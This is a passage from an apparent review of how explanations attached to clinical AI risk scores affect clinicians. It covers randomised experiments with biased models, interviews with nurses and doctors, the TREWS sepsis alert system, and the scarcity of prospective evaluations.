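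Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians both good and bad AI advice in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The team assigned 226 of them to see an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the team had deliberately biased.

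Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the results. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. Because they saw both, the gain can't all be credited to the explanations. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about one extra wrong diagnosis in every nine, and the explanations did not prevent the harm.

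The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that revealed the AI's fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still didn't recover from the bad advice. This is evidence against Cinà and colleagues' hope that a doctor will notice an odd explanation and discount the score.

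This evidence isn't decisive, because the explanations marked areas of a chest X-ray, and Cinà and colleagues argue that images are the hard case. A doctor might find it easier to question a display that attributed most of a patient's pneumonia risk to the entry "age 84". But age is a plausible reason for a high risk, so she might accept the explanation without questioning it.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes another imaging study, which separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with both. The last increase was not statistically significant and amounts to about 7 of the 875 readings.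 Since the heatmap always came last, that gain could have come from looking at the scan again.

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, August 2026) reported on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged medical images. The study found that adding an explanation could do more harm than good in some situations, possibly because reasons make a recommendation more persuasive.

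### What clinicians ask for

Interviews show what clinicians want from a deterioration score, but not whether they would use it well. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals. Both hospitals use Q-ADDS, a points score similar to NEWS. The larger one had about 150,000 alerts in 2019, more than one per admission.

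The clinicians wanted information that the score leaves out, such as how a patient's readings had changed, what was normal for that patient and which drugs they were taking. A low oxygen reading may be an emergency in one patient but normal for another with chronic lung disease. Doctors tended to want the probability of a specific event, while nurses were more interested in what to do at each score.

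Several participants worried about tunnel vision. A nurse educator had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis after a warning and overlook something more obvious. Blythe and colleagues therefore advise against suggesting a diagnosis before someone has examined the patient. An attribution could also cause tunnel vision without naming a disease, since a white cell count at the top of the display already suggests infection.

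The participants also wanted to know how the score worked, and nurses complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand it. Q-ADDS is a table of points that anyone can add up, so they evidently needed more than an explanation of the arithmetic. A junior doctor wanted to be able to change the reading that was not a concern and see the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test, which would show the doctor how much the alert depended on that one reading.

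In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians who discussed a deterioration model called CONCERN wanted to know both how it worked in general and why each patient received their score. One physician asked what "vital sign frequency" meant as an input. Nurses check vital signs more often when a patient worries them, so if that frequency raised the score, an explanation that named it would show the doctor that a colleague was worried. An explanation that listed only "vital signs" would suggest that the readings were abnormal.

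Staff can like a chart without knowing what its numbers mean. The heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* praised the colours and bars of Shapley charts and the quick overview they gave. One said that the top factor was just what they would have guessed, which would be a judgement of plausibility. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Participants also asked for normal ranges and trends over time, which the bars do not show.

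As earlier sections showed, two attribution methods can explain the same score differently. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses how they would interpret such differences. For one patient, whose alert was correct, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the second method's three factors was.

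The disagreement didn't bother the clinicians much. One senior nurse would take the alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", and 12 of the 14 saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient. This is a sensible way to use an alert, and it makes the attribution nearly irrelevant. But the predictions in both scenarios were correct. In practice, a clinician doesn't know whether an alert is right, and the explanation is supposed to help her judge that.

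Ten of the 14 asked for information they could act on, especially trends in physiology. A senior nurse said everyone already knows that a long stay raises the risk of complications, so highlighting it adds little. Such an explanation fails the second of the four tests for an actionable explanation, that it should tell the reader something new. Rahman and colleagues also concluded that explanations matter most when a tool is new or its user is inexperienced, and less once clinicians have seen how well the tool performs.

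### Phrases from the notes

Because clinicians ask for context, explanations may need to draw on more than codes and results. *Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) uses clinical notes to explain alerts from pCART, a score that identifies children in hospital who are at risk of deteriorating. Using 39,406 admissions to a children's hospital in Wisconsin, the team trained a transformer to predict from the previous 12 hours of notes whether pCART would flag the child. They then used the transformer's attention to highlight the phrases that mattered most for an alert, such as "rapid breathing", "grunting" and "distension".

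The highlighted phrases explain the transformer's prediction of pCART's alerts, not pCART's own calculation. Like the surrogate that Huang and colleagues built, the transformer imitates another model, and it uses different information from pCART. Its AUROC for predicting pCART's alerts was 0.805, so it must sometimes attribute an alert to certain phrases when pCART raised it for other reasons. A display should therefore present the phrases as notes relevant to the alert, not as the causes of the score.

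The highlighted phrases may still be more useful than a faithful attribution. A doctor called to a child she has never met may not have read the nurse's note about grunting, a sign that a child is struggling to breathe, so she would learn from the phrase what to examine. The nurse who wrote the note would learn nothing from it. Another highlighted phrase, "fall risk", probably comes from a routine assessment, so it may be less informative. The paper evaluates the phrases by whether they look clinically sensible and reports no test with clinicians.

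### Explanations on working wards

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed to detect sepsis, showed clinicians explanations during routine care. Its alert page listed the measurements in the model and starred the most important ones, without giving numbers for their importance. The software chose which to star by replacing each value with the population average and measuring how much the risk changed, which is deletion with an average patient as the baseline.

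Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a community hospital. Clinicians had too little time to explore features such as the importance of each measurement, and didn't think understanding the logic of a single alert would change their decisions. Some wrongly believed that TREWS simply checked whether values had crossed fixed limits. They trusted it anyway, because they had watched it work, colleagues had recommended it and they knew researchers had validated it.

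Clinicians also wanted to check an alert against the patient in front of them. After early feedback, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. They gave up some lead time so that a doctor who came to the bedside would find something wrong. If clinicians seldom looked closely at the starred features, those features can't have been the main source of confidence.

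Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS sent 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of them, 53 per cent within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated. A companion study in 2022 found that patients did better when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly.

That result can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the page showed stars both for patients whose sepsis was confirmed promptly and for the others. It is also uncertain evidence for the alert itself, because clinicians may confirm sepsis fastest in patients with the clearest signs, or on wards with enough staff, and those patients could do better for other reasons. To measure the effect of the stars, a hospital would have to show them to some randomly chosen clinicians and hide them from the rest.

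If the stars lowered the risk of death from 10 to 9 per cent, such a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, and more if it randomised whole wards. Changes in behaviour are easier to detect. The trial would need about 1,550 alerts in each group to detect a rise from 53 to 58 per cent in the share evaluated within an hour. TREWS sent that many in less than three months.

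Alerts often change little, even when their explanations are not in question. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey in which 180 nurses and 107 prescribers, including doctors, evaluated 362 alerts from a different sepsis warning system. Only 30 per cent of the nurses and 9 per cent of the prescribers reported that an alert had changed the patient's management.

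Many studies of sepsis models offer explanations, but few test them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in intensive care patients with sepsis. Some form of explanation appeared in 64 of them, but only three of the 75 evaluated a model prospectively. At least 61 of the 64 therefore provide no prospective evidence, and explanations computed after a patient's care has ended can't have changed that care. Mazza and colleagues also found little evaluation of how the models fit into clinical work, and judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

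*Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat in the MIMIC databases, is typical. It uses Shapley values to make its models more transparent, but acknowledges that it did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use them. Nagendran, Festor and Faisal (2024) note that, across the field, few evaluations of explanations involve clinicians, and few of those measure what physicians do in realistic conditions.

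No trial appears to have tested whether attributions to single entries in a patient's record change treatment or improve outcomes. Brown and colleagues tested such attributions but measured only ratings and rankings. TREWS starred whole measurements without a comparison group, and the randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues used images. ARES had not had formal usability testing when its paper appeared, so nobody knows how a doctor would interpret the jump in risk at the Boston patient's breathing tube.
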